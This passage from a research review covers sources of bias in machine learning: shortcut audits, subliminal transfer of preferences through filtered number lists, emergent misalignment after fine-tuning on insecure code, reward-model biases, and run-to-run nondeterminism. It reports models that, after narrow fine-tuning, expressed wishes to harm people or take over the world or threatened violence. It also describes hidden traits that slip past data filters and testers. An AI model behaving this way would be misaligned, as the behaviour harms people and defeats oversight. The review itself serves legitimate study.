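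An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores well on both measures, because it must help predict the label and be detectable by the network. Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public set of 25,331 skin-lesion images, after excluding images with missing information.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
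| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image size and year of collection ranked as the greatest risks. Neither has anything to do with cancer, but both can act as proxies for the camera or the clinic. The software resized every picture to the same dimensions before the networks received it, so the guessing network must have recovered the original size from other traces in the image.

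The zero for skin colour means only that skin colour doesn't predict the diagnosis in this data set, so a network gains nothing by using it as a shortcut. A network could still be less accurate on dark skin if the set contains few examples of it, and utility doesn't measure that.

Drenkow and colleagues ran an experiment to measure how much a utility as small as 0.05 could harm a model's performance. They inserted an artificial mark into the pictures, such as a watermark in a fixed place. At first the mark matched the label perfectly, and they then weakened the match by reversing it for a random share of the pictures. They trained a model at each strength of match and tested it twice, once with the mark as in training and once with the mark always pointing to the wrong answer. At the utility of the riskiest real attributes, the AUC was about 0.2 lower in the second test. The AUC is the chance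 that a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Because the researchers controlled the mark, they can attribute the drop to it. But the second test is more severe than most real changes. When a hospital buys new cameras, the old link between camera and cancer usually disappears rather than reversing, so the drop should be smaller. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method, tested it on hundreds of trained models and found that it reliably identified almost invisible artificial marks.

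G-AUDIT also works on text. Drenkow and colleagues applied it to 5,201 excerpts from medical records, which a model has to classify by whether the doctor's wording stigmatizes the patient. In two of the three tasks, the note's clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But specialty can be a proxy for both. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients in these records were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

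G-AUDIT can only score recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues didn't include rulers or ink among the attributes they audited for the skin images, so neither of these shortcuts received a score. They argue that G-AUDIT would have found other shortcuts that researchers discovered by looking through X-rays, such as watermarks and chest drains, but it could have done so only if the records stated which X-rays contained them. A high score for image size might still prompt someone to compare pictures from different clinics and notice the rulers.

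Scoring attributes one at a time also misses combinations. In the XOR task that LaBonte and Muthukumar studied, the first two entries together determine the answer, but each has zero utility by itself. When G-AUDIT flags an attribute, an expert still has to decide whether it is a shortcut or a legitimate medical sign.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Language models can also pick up a preference from patterns that no reader would recognize, unlike rulers and cameras, which someone could record. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat their experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

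Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, then trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists, a step called fine-tuning because it further trains a finished model. When the researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

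The numbers have to come from a teacher with the preference. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained a control student on numbers from a teacher given a neutral instruction. In the students that learned from biased teachers, training produced an internal shift closely aligned with the shift the biased instruction produced in the teacher. The control student's shift was only slightly aligned with the biased teacher's.

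According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but less consistently in open-weight models. It also failed when teacher and student started from different random weights. Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why a shared start helps, which a simplified calculation can illustrate.

Suppose the preference changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs then change by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student starts from the same original weights and takes a training step of size η towards the teacher's outputs, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. Multiplying this by Δ shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

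Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, whatever the topic of the training text. Imitating the teacher's numbers can therefore bring the student closer to the teacher in other ways. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different J, and the result could be negative. The calculation doesn't show that the student will come to love cats, since a small movement toward the teacher may not change any of its answers.

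It also doesn't show that transfer between different models is impossible. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this by varying what the teacher and student had in common. The team used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers had trained versions with different starting weights or different data. Some published Pythia models that supposedly had different starting weights turned out to have the same ones, so the team trained new models.

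For each condition, the table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median rise in the probability that those students named the animal. "Different data" means a different order of the same data for Pythia and a different collection of text for OLMo.

| Starting weights | Data | Pythia: share | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: share | OLMo: median rise |
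|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Same | Different | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Different | Same | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Different | Different | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

Transfer was strongest between copies of the same model, but it occurred in every condition far more often than chance would explain, so shared starting weights help but aren't necessary. For OLMo, sharing only the starting weights helped transfer no more than sharing only the data. The practical risk from unrelated models is harder to judge, because the typical rise was small, at one to three points, and the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed such long training that the students got worse at predicting ordinary text.

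### How fragile the transfer is

Nief and colleagues object that subliminal learning depends on details of the training method. They used LoRA, a common technique that keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the addition can be. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, 8.9% of answers contained the word "wolf" before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the share was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead.

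Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small Pythia model when they trained all its weights, so the effect does not require LoRA. They also found it with plain stochastic gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had reported was not enough to produce it. But nobody has shown that the effect is stable across training methods.

It also depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction that software places before a conversation. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student with a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. At rank 8, 97.9% of its answers contained "wolf" under that prompt, but only 0.9% did under Qwen's default prompt. They take this as evidence that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on behaviour. But it also makes a hidden bias harder to detect, because a tester who used the wrong system prompt would conclude that the student had no bias toward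 wolves.

A tester may also look for the wrong preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes acquire a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. Nief and colleagues saw students choose the wolverine when their teachers preferred wolves, and bees when their teachers preferred dragonflies.

### Why filtering the text can fail

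The filtered text in these experiments contains nothing about animals. To investigate what was left, Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased Pythia teacher began its answers with each number, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's lists with a random draw from those frequencies. The new lists had no meaningful order, but they still produced between 40% and 92% of the original transfer. For OLMo the range was only 5% to 36%, and in earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the effect. In those models the signal seems to depend more on which numbers occur together.

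*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that transfer depends mostly on a few positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. Hiding these positions from the student removes most of the effect. To hide them, a developer would have to compare the teacher with other versions of it, and a developer who suspects nothing has no reason to do that.

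In one common form of training, the student writes a passage and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next token. Tang and colleagues removed passages that mentioned the chosen animal, but the teacher's probabilities still passed on its preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Ignoring the probabilities for animal names greatly weakened the transfer in the versions they tested, though some of it remained between copies of the same model. With this form of training, a developer would have to check the probabilities as well as the text.

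### Narrow training with broad effects

A data set whose content is plainly visible can also change how a model behaves on other subjects. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code changed its answers to questions unrelated to programming. The training set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that had a security flaw. After this training, the model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

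In one control, a model trained on secure code did not show the effect, so training on code was not enough to cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes another control, which used nearly identical insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the effect disappeared, so it apparently depended on the setting in which the assistant gave people flawed code.

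*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the size of the effect depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues reported about 20% misaligned answers to eight questions they had selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

Replications have confirmed the effect in GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also produced it with wrong advice on subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, so the errors that people checking training data are most likely to miss were no less harmful.

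Schreiber and Goldstein tested how general the effect is. They trained 12 open models separately on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds, and had each model complete 240 sentences. One sentence began with being betrayed by a trusted person. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with ending the friendship when trained on secure code, but with threatening the person with a gun when trained on insecure code. Another language model scored each completion from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted the effect as present only if the model trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the one trained on secure code.

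Two of the 12 models, both very large, showed the effect with both seeds, and three others showed it with only one. Bad medical advice had a stronger effect and lowered the scores of all 12 models, though the test sentences are also closer to that subject.

The effect usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven combinations of model and seed that developed it from insecure code, stopping earlier would have kept at least 90% of the coding skill without significant misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore regard it as an avoidable result of training for too long. But developers would have to check for misalignment to know when to stop, because testing only the coding task would not reveal it.

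### Whether the effect is real misalignment

Several researchers doubt that the usual measurements show what they seem to. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, trained two models on harmless but unusual preferences, one on aesthetic taste and the other on scatology. The usual scoring rule classed 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) from the first model as misaligned, and 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) from the second. The reported rate in an earlier experiment with deliberately harmful code was 4.01%.

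These rates show that a rate of 5% means little without a comparison, though they come from different experiments and so don't prove that harmless data are as bad as harmful data. Either strange but harmless data can make a model misaligned, or the scoring rule counts merely strange answers as misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison with secure code addresses part of this problem by subtracting the effect of training on any code.

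*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or cut-off. The usual test also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but the effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. When the researchers controlled for length, the models could become misaligned again.

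These objections weaken claims about how common and lasting the effect is, but they don't explain away the results for GPT-4o, where the secure-code and security-course controls both indicate that the content and framing of the data caused it.

### Biases that reward models inherit

In the experiments so far, researchers changed the data and kept the starting model the same. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, training different starting models on the same data. They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give answers people prefer. Developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning an existing language model on pairs of answers in which people have chosen the better one.

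The researchers began with ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while the Gemma-based models gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

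These ten models differed in many ways, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a small Gemma model with identical settings on the same set of about 77,000 preference pairs. The gap between them was widest at the start and narrowed during the first third of training, but then stopped shrinking. In further runs with more data, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 pairs.

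Both reward models were trained on exactly the same preference data, so checking those data could not have revealed why they disagreed. The disagreement came from the earlier training of the Llama and Gemma models they were built on. Christian and colleagues found the same difference between those models before any preference training.

The experiment measured scores for single words, mostly along one dimension of values. It didn't measure how much of the difference carries over to a chatbot trained with those scores. It also doesn't show which of the two reward models is biased in the normative sense, because nobody has established how much people in general prefer "love" to "freedom".

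### From constructed data to ordinary training

These experiments show that a feature of the training data can cause a bias, but not how often it does in ordinary training, where a model learns from many sources at once. A training set in which every answer contains a security flaw is as artificial as a language model that researchers deliberately give a hidden objective.

Mixing ordinary data into the training set can greatly reduce emergent misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six models trained on risky or harmful advice, with ordinary conversations making up half of the data. Only one showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%. But dilution may not always help, since *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. It is therefore hard to predict from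 either result how a few bad examples scattered through a large, varied dataset would affect a model.

The biases studied are also simpler than those that matter most in practice. Researchers choose animals because a preference for owls is easy to measure and harmless. A tendency to reject certain loan applicants may not pass from teacher to student as easily. Blank and colleagues found that even some animal preferences failed to transfer, including those for raccoons and giraffes. When they added the shift that the biased instruction produced inside the teacher directly to the original model, it didn't favour these animals either.

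Tracing a bias in a commercial model back to its data would require the original training set and enough computing power to retrain the model without the suspected part. Outsiders normally have neither. Even a developer with both would need more than one pair of runs, because the result can vary with the random seed. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained Llama-3.1-70B on secure and insecure code, the difference in scores was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other. Only the larger difference was statistically significant, so the first seed alone would have given no reliable evidence that the insecure code had done harm.

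## Experiments that repeat training or computation with tiny differences

Schreiber and Goldstein got different answers with two random seeds, although they used the same data and starting model. To measure how much a network's behaviour depends on such chance differences, researchers repeat the training on the same data and change almost nothing. They can also repeat a trained network's computation without retraining it.

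### Changing one of two identical training runs

Kwok and colleagues train a network for a while, copy it, and slightly change the weights of one copy. Both copies then finish training on the same examples in the same order, so any final difference between them comes from that change. The change either points in a random direction or imitates one extra training step.

The simplest way to compare the finished copies is the distance between their weights. A second measure, the loss barrier, shows whether the copies have settled on separate solutions. The researchers mix the two sets of weights, θ and θ′, in every proportion α and look for the mixture whose loss L rises furthest above what the two copies would lead one to expect:

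barrier = max over α of [L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)].

When the barrier is near zero, the mixtures work about as well as the copies, while a high barrier means that the copies lie in separate valleys, with worse networks between them.

A tiny network shows why a high barrier can mislead. Each of its two neurons multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, and the network outputs their sum. With weights 1 and −1, the network removes the sign from any number, so 3 and −3 both give 3. Swapping the weights to −1 and 1 doesn't change the output. Halfway between these two settings, both weights are 0, so the output is always 0. The barrier is high even though the two networks behave identically and differ only in the order of their neurons.

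Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as they could, but the barrier didn't fall. They also compared the copies' activations, the numbers the neurons produce for a given input, using a measure that ignores the order of the neurons. Copies with higher barriers had less similar activations. A better matching method might still lower some barriers, but together the two results suggest that the copies had learned different functions.

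The effect of a change depended heavily on when it was made. In a small image classifier, changing the weights by 0.01% of their initial scale at the very start of training produced a large barrier. The same change had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier. Larger batches, a slower increase in step size at the start, and wider, shallower networks all made training more stable, but even combining them didn't remove the sensitivity at the start.

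Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, ran a similar experiment with changes of about 10⁻⁷. In VGG-16, an image classifier, a barrier appeared only if they made the change before about step 2,500 and compared the networks after that step. In ResNet-20, another image classifier, the turning point came between steps 100 and 500. They conjecture that the turning point separates a chaotic phase of training from a stable one.

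Both studies found that the early phase is the most sensitive, but Kwok and colleagues varied the size of the change and found that stability kept increasing throughout training. Zhou and colleagues report only one size, 10⁻⁷, so their turning point may just be where changes of that size stop mattering. The early phase may also not be the only sensitive one, since *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* found a sensitive moment partway through the training of a language model.

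### What this means for fine-tuning

Many developers download a trained model and fine-tune it instead of training a network from random weights. In the image classifiers that Kwok and colleagues studied, this largely avoided the sensitive phase, especially when the first round of training had been long.

Language models were less predictable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT that had already been trained for 20,000, 200,000 or 2 million steps. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most training had the highest barriers. They saw the same tendency when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger model, on mathematics problems. They suspect that very long training can make a model brittle, but they didn't test that explanation.

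In these language models, the distance between the weights was also a poor predictor of the height of the barrier. A developer therefore can't conclude that two fine-tuned copies are interchangeable just because their weights are close.

A barrier also doesn't measure how many people would get a different decision. Zhou and colleagues came closer by measuring the disagreement rate, the share of test pictures that two networks label differently. This rate was high when the change came early. They also cite earlier work in which two independently trained networks disagreed about as often as each one made mistakes. If that held for the yes-or-no model in the earlier example, which makes 478 mistakes in 10,000 cases, two versions of it would disagree on about 478 people, and each would make about 239 mistakes that the other avoids.

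### Fairness in runs with the same seed

Such disagreements matter more if they affect some groups more than others. Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, trained image classifiers with 27 techniques, 22 of them meant to reduce bias, and repeated each training 16 times. The 16 runs used the same seed and differed only because the software does many calculations in parallel and rounds the results.

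One of the study's measures was demographic parity, defined here as the gap between the rates at which men and women receive a given label. For one technique, applied to photographs of faces, the gap was 27.3% in the fairest run and 39.9% in the least fair. This range of 12.6 percentage points was the largest in the study. For a network that learned to label everyday scenes, the gap varied by less than 0.1 points between runs.

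However, that small figure is an average over many labels, which can hide instability much as an average over people does. For one label in the same network, another measure, called disparate impact, went from 0% (completely fair) in one run to 100% (completely unfair) in another.

Small variations between runs also matter when the results fall on both sides of a limit. Qian and colleagues treated a disparate impact above 20% as unfair, a threshold that has come up in a US legal case. Two runs of one technique had disparate impacts of 17.9% and 20.4%, so the technique would have passed or failed depending on which run someone tested.

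Comparing methods on a single run of each can make the more biased one look less biased. One debiasing technique scored 6.1% for bias in one run, while a run of the ordinary network scored 7.8%. Averaged over 16 runs, the debiased network scored 8.7% and the ordinary one 7.4%. Such a reversal was possible in 14 of the 154 comparisons. Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on fairness and found that only about a third had used repeated runs.

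### The order of the training data

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) investigated which source of randomness affects group fairness most. They trained a small network to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They measured fairness by averaging the gaps between men and women in true positive and false positive rates.

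The researchers trained 50 networks with different starting weights but the same order of examples, and 50 with the same starting weights but different orders. In each run they recorded the gap after every epoch (one pass through the training data). The gap rose and fell almost in step across runs that shared the same order, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 across runs that shared only the starting weights.

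The order of the batches matters because each batch moves the weights towards fitting its own examples, and no later batch offsets the effect of the last ones. Ganesh and colleagues took networks with very different training histories and trained them further on an identical sequence of batches. The networks' fairness scores converged well before the end of one epoch. The share of people whose predicted class changed during training was almost twice as high among high-earning women, the smallest group in the data, as in any other group.

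This also means that someone can manipulate the gap without changing the data. Ganesh and colleagues arranged an epoch so that its final batches contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. Training for one such epoch reduced the gap about as much as established debiasing methods did, while a ratio of one to three widened it. An auditor who checked only the contents of the data set, and not the order in which the network received them, would miss this.

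If the most recent batches largely determine the gap, a single training run could substitute for many, because the gap's variation from epoch to epoch should resemble its variation between runs. Ganesh and colleagues found no significant difference between the two distributions, and using a single run takes about one-fiftieth of the computing. But this doesn't prove that the distributions are the same, and their main network had only a single hidden layer of 64 neurons.

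Qian and colleagues' experiment is another reason to doubt that data order always dominates. All 16 runs of each technique used the same order, so order can't explain why the runs differed. Deep image classifiers may be sensitive to rounding in a way the small income network is not, as Kwok and colleagues' experiments suggest.

### A later test with speech recognition

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, tested whether the seed has a similar effect on a speech-recognition model. They fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B on 460 hours of recorded speech with up to six seeds. For comparison, they also varied how strongly the model compresses the audio, a design choice that they expected to affect fairness. They measured the word error rate of each group and calculated

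normalized gap = (highest group rate − lowest group rate) / overall rate.

In a balanced set of nine runs, with three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups and compression for 8.3%. For the gender and age gaps, compression accounted for about 90%. So the seed sometimes matters more than a deliberate design choice.

The usual test, on held-out speech from the same source as the training data, would not have revealed the problem, because the error rate varied by only 0.04 percentage points across six seeds. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, it varied by 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the held-out speech did worst on Common Voice. Underspecification would produce this pattern.

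Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their test of accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. The uncertainty from the choice of recordings fell ninefold, but the spread between seeds barely changed. If each run had made its errors independently on different recordings, the errors would have averaged out in the larger test, and the runs would have become more alike. The gaps therefore varied because the runs differed in how well they recognized whole groups, not only because the test contained few speakers from some groups.

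They are more cautious about another explanation, that some runs are worse for everyone. For accents, the ratio between the highest and lowest group rates had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall error rate, so it provides little information about fairness itself. For ethnicity, the correlation between the normalized gap and the overall error rate was only 0.31.

The results support Ganesh and colleagues on data order but don't settle the question. All the runs began from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the examples and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With dropout turned off, 78% of the spread in the ethnicity gap remained. Data order is the likely cause of the remaining spread, but Ginjala and colleagues didn't eliminate differences in rounding.

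More data reduced the seed's effect, but not consistently. With 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed had a larger effect than compression in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23 with 460 hours. But the spread across seeds grew by more than a third between 100 and 460 hours, and it also grew when training lasted three epochs instead of one.

### When averaging makes a gap disappear

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) argues that variance causes much of the unfairness that researchers observe in classification. It reports that predictions became fair after ensembling, or combining the outputs of many models.

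Suppose one network approves men 3 percentage points more often than women, and another approves women 3 points more often than men. Most fairness measures ignore which group is favored, so each network has a gap of 3 points and the average gap is also 3. But someone who picks one of the two at random for each applicant would approve men and women equally often.

If the signed gap between two groups follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8σ. Runs with a standard deviation of 3 points would show an average gap of 2.4 points even though the training method favours neither group on average. Researchers who repeat a run should therefore record which group each network favours as well as the size of the gap.

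Ensembling can't remove a gap that always disadvantages the same group. In the experiment by Ginjala and colleagues, Black speakers had the highest error rate of all ethnic groups at every compression level. The size of this disadvantage was unstable, though. At the standard level, their error rate varied by 4.68 points across six seeds.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Since the computer rounds after each step, the order of the steps can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a blog post by the company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example:

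(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰, so it disappears. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with numbers of more ordinary size in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models. The next number above 1 in BF16 is about 1.0078, and the computer rounds anything in between to the nearer of the two. The example adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.

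- Adding the small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result. But FP32 also rounds, and other sums still depend on the order.

A user who sends the same prompt twice can get different answers depending on how busy the service is. To save time, a server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which the user doesn't control, can change the order in which the software adds numbers. Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), argues that the changing number of requests on the server is the main reason language models' answers vary, and that parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, a common explanation, are rarely the cause.

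The content of the other requests in the same batch may also matter. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran test questions alongside other, randomly chosen questions, with 50 runs per configuration. The next-token probabilities changed from run to run even though the batch size was fixed within each configuration.

### How a near-tie changes the text

Most of these changes have no visible effect, because the most probable token is usually much more probable than the next one. Yuan and colleagues show an exception. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same text so far, both had about 46.6%, but "have" was higher by a hundredth of a percentage point. The software always picked the most probable token, so the first answer continued with "know" and the second with "have".

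This shift could come from a single rounding step. The ratio of the two probabilities in the first run corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between the tokens' scores, which is the spacing of BF16 numbers between 16 and 32. If the scores lay in that range, moving one of them to the neighbouring BF16 number would produce the tie.

When only two tokens compete, the probability p of the first depends on how far its score is ahead. A small change δ in that lead changes the probability by about

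p(1 − p)δ.

A small change δ in an option's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. This is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099δ at p = 0.99, about 25 times less. Fu and colleagues found that in all their models, scores varied by similar amounts whatever the probability, but probabilities varied noticeably only when they were well away from 0 and 1. They suggest that developers could estimate a model's instability from a single run by counting how often the leading options have similar probabilities.

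*Numerical Instability and Chaos* examined such ties more closely. The researchers altered the internal representation of the prompt "The capital of France is" until the two leading tokens almost tied, then applied a fine grid of further changes no larger than 10⁻⁸ in either direction. The winning token changed between neighbouring grid points about 16% of the time, and a map of the winners showed about 800 separate patches. Rounding therefore makes the choice practically arbitrary near a tie.

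But the researchers constructed this tie. On the ordinary prompts in the study, the leading token's score was on average 0.5 to 1.0 higher than the next token's. The researchers also blame rounding for failures in systems where several language models work together, citing reported failure rates of 23% and 31%, but they didn't test any such system.

### How much the answers vary

Yuan and colleagues ran four small language models on 12 set-ups, which differed in the type of graphics processor (two types), the number of processors (two or four), and the batch size (three sizes). The models always took the most probable token, so without rounding differences each model would have produced the same text on all 12 set-ups. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points. AIME'24 contains 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 contains 500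 mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first two models write long chains of thought, which give near-ties more chances to occur. On AIME'24, the length of their answers to the same problem also varied, with a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the 9.15 points amount to fewer than three problems.

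In BF16, the first model's outputs diverged on more than 90% of the MATH500 problems, but its accuracy varied by only about one percentage point. Many of the differences must have been changes in wording that didn't affect the answer, though some answers may also have switched from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, largely canceling out in the accuracy score.

In FP32, only 2.2% of the texts diverged. Of the two explanations compared in the theory section, this result fits better with the one in which texts diverge when a small, roughly constant difference meets a near-tie. It fits less well with exponential growth of differences, unless that growth is very slow. FP32 rounds about 65,000 times more finely than BF16, but if differences grew exponentially at 0.1 per token, this would delay divergence by only about 110 tokens, and most long answers would still diverge.

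The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues found that probabilities varied more with larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller ones. The experiments aren't directly comparable, since Fu and colleagues used one processor and changed the other prompts in the batch, while Yuan and colleagues compared different set-ups. Neither result justifies choosing a batch size to make a service more stable.

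### What the fixes cost

Yuan and colleagues report that running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, which they consider impractical for many services. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the texts diverged. But LayerCast still runs every calculation in FP32, so it mainly saves memory.

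More precise arithmetic makes harmful rounding less common but does not eliminate it. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* found the same unstable behaviour in BF16, FP32 and a 64-bit format, though at different scales.

That study proposes averaging many computations with a little random noise added to each. A single computation gave an estimate of the model's sensitivity above 900, although the theoretical maximum was 615. With 100 computations, the estimate settled near 600. The study describes the extra computation as negligible, but 100 computations require far more computing than one. The experiment improved a measurement of sensitivity but didn't show that a model's answers become more consistent.

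Thinking Machines has published code that addresses the cause it identified by making the calculations independent of the batch size. Someone who only wants to evaluate a model can instead run the test several times without changing the arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling the model's tokens at random and reporting the average accuracy with its margin of error.

### How many runs are enough

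Testing one trained network can show how that network treats the groups in the test. It can't show that the training method is fair, or that the next version will be. Ginjala and colleagues turned their measurements into a rule for comparing two methods. If the results of a method vary between seeds with a standard deviation σ, the difference between two single runs varies with √2σ. Chance alone will therefore produce differences of up to

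1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ

in 95% of comparisons. For the gap between ethnic groups σ was 0.108, so two systems tested once each must differ by more than 0.30 before the difference means anything.

Smaller differences between methods take more runs to detect. Detecting a true difference d with 80% probability takes about 15.7(σ/d)² runs of each method, where σ is the standard deviation across runs. For the ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate among ethnic groups, σ was 0.278, so detecting a difference of 0.5 takes five runs of each method, and detecting 0.25 takes 20. Ginjala and colleagues warn that they estimated σ from only six runs, so these numbers are rough.

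Repeated training also lets developers choose the run with the best result. If only one run in ten meets a fairness limit, a developer who trains 20 networks has an 88% chance of finding at least one that meets it. Releasing that network can be reasonable, because it may really be fairer than the others. But part of its good score may be due to chance in the test, and the next retraining will probably lose the advantage. If the developer reports only the successful run, regulators and customers cannot tell that it was selected from many.

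Outsiders can do much less. They can send the same prompt to a service repeatedly, which exposes instability from rounding and random token choice, but not instability between training runs.

Even unlimited repetition would miss a bias that is the same in every run. Yuan and colleagues got identical accuracy on AIME'24 from all 12 set-ups in FP32, and they needed the answer key to tell how many answers were wrong. Ginjala and colleagues could see that Black speakers fared worst because they had correct transcripts and knew each speaker's ethnicity. Without those records, they could have seen from the six seeds that the transcripts varied, but not which speakers the errors affected most.

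## Tests that change one detail of the input

A steady bias affects every repeated run in the same way, so researchers have to change the input to detect it. In a paired-input test, they give a model two versions of the same case that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's name, and compare the decisions. If that detail should make no difference, researchers can use the test without knowing the right decision.

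Economists developed this design to study employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious résumés with names typical of either Black or white Americans, and Arcuschin and colleagues cite their result as a 50% gap in callbacks. A recruiter who received the same résumé twice under different names would notice, so field experiments have to vary the applications or the employers. A language model has no record of earlier runs unless the software puts one in the prompt, so testers can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name.

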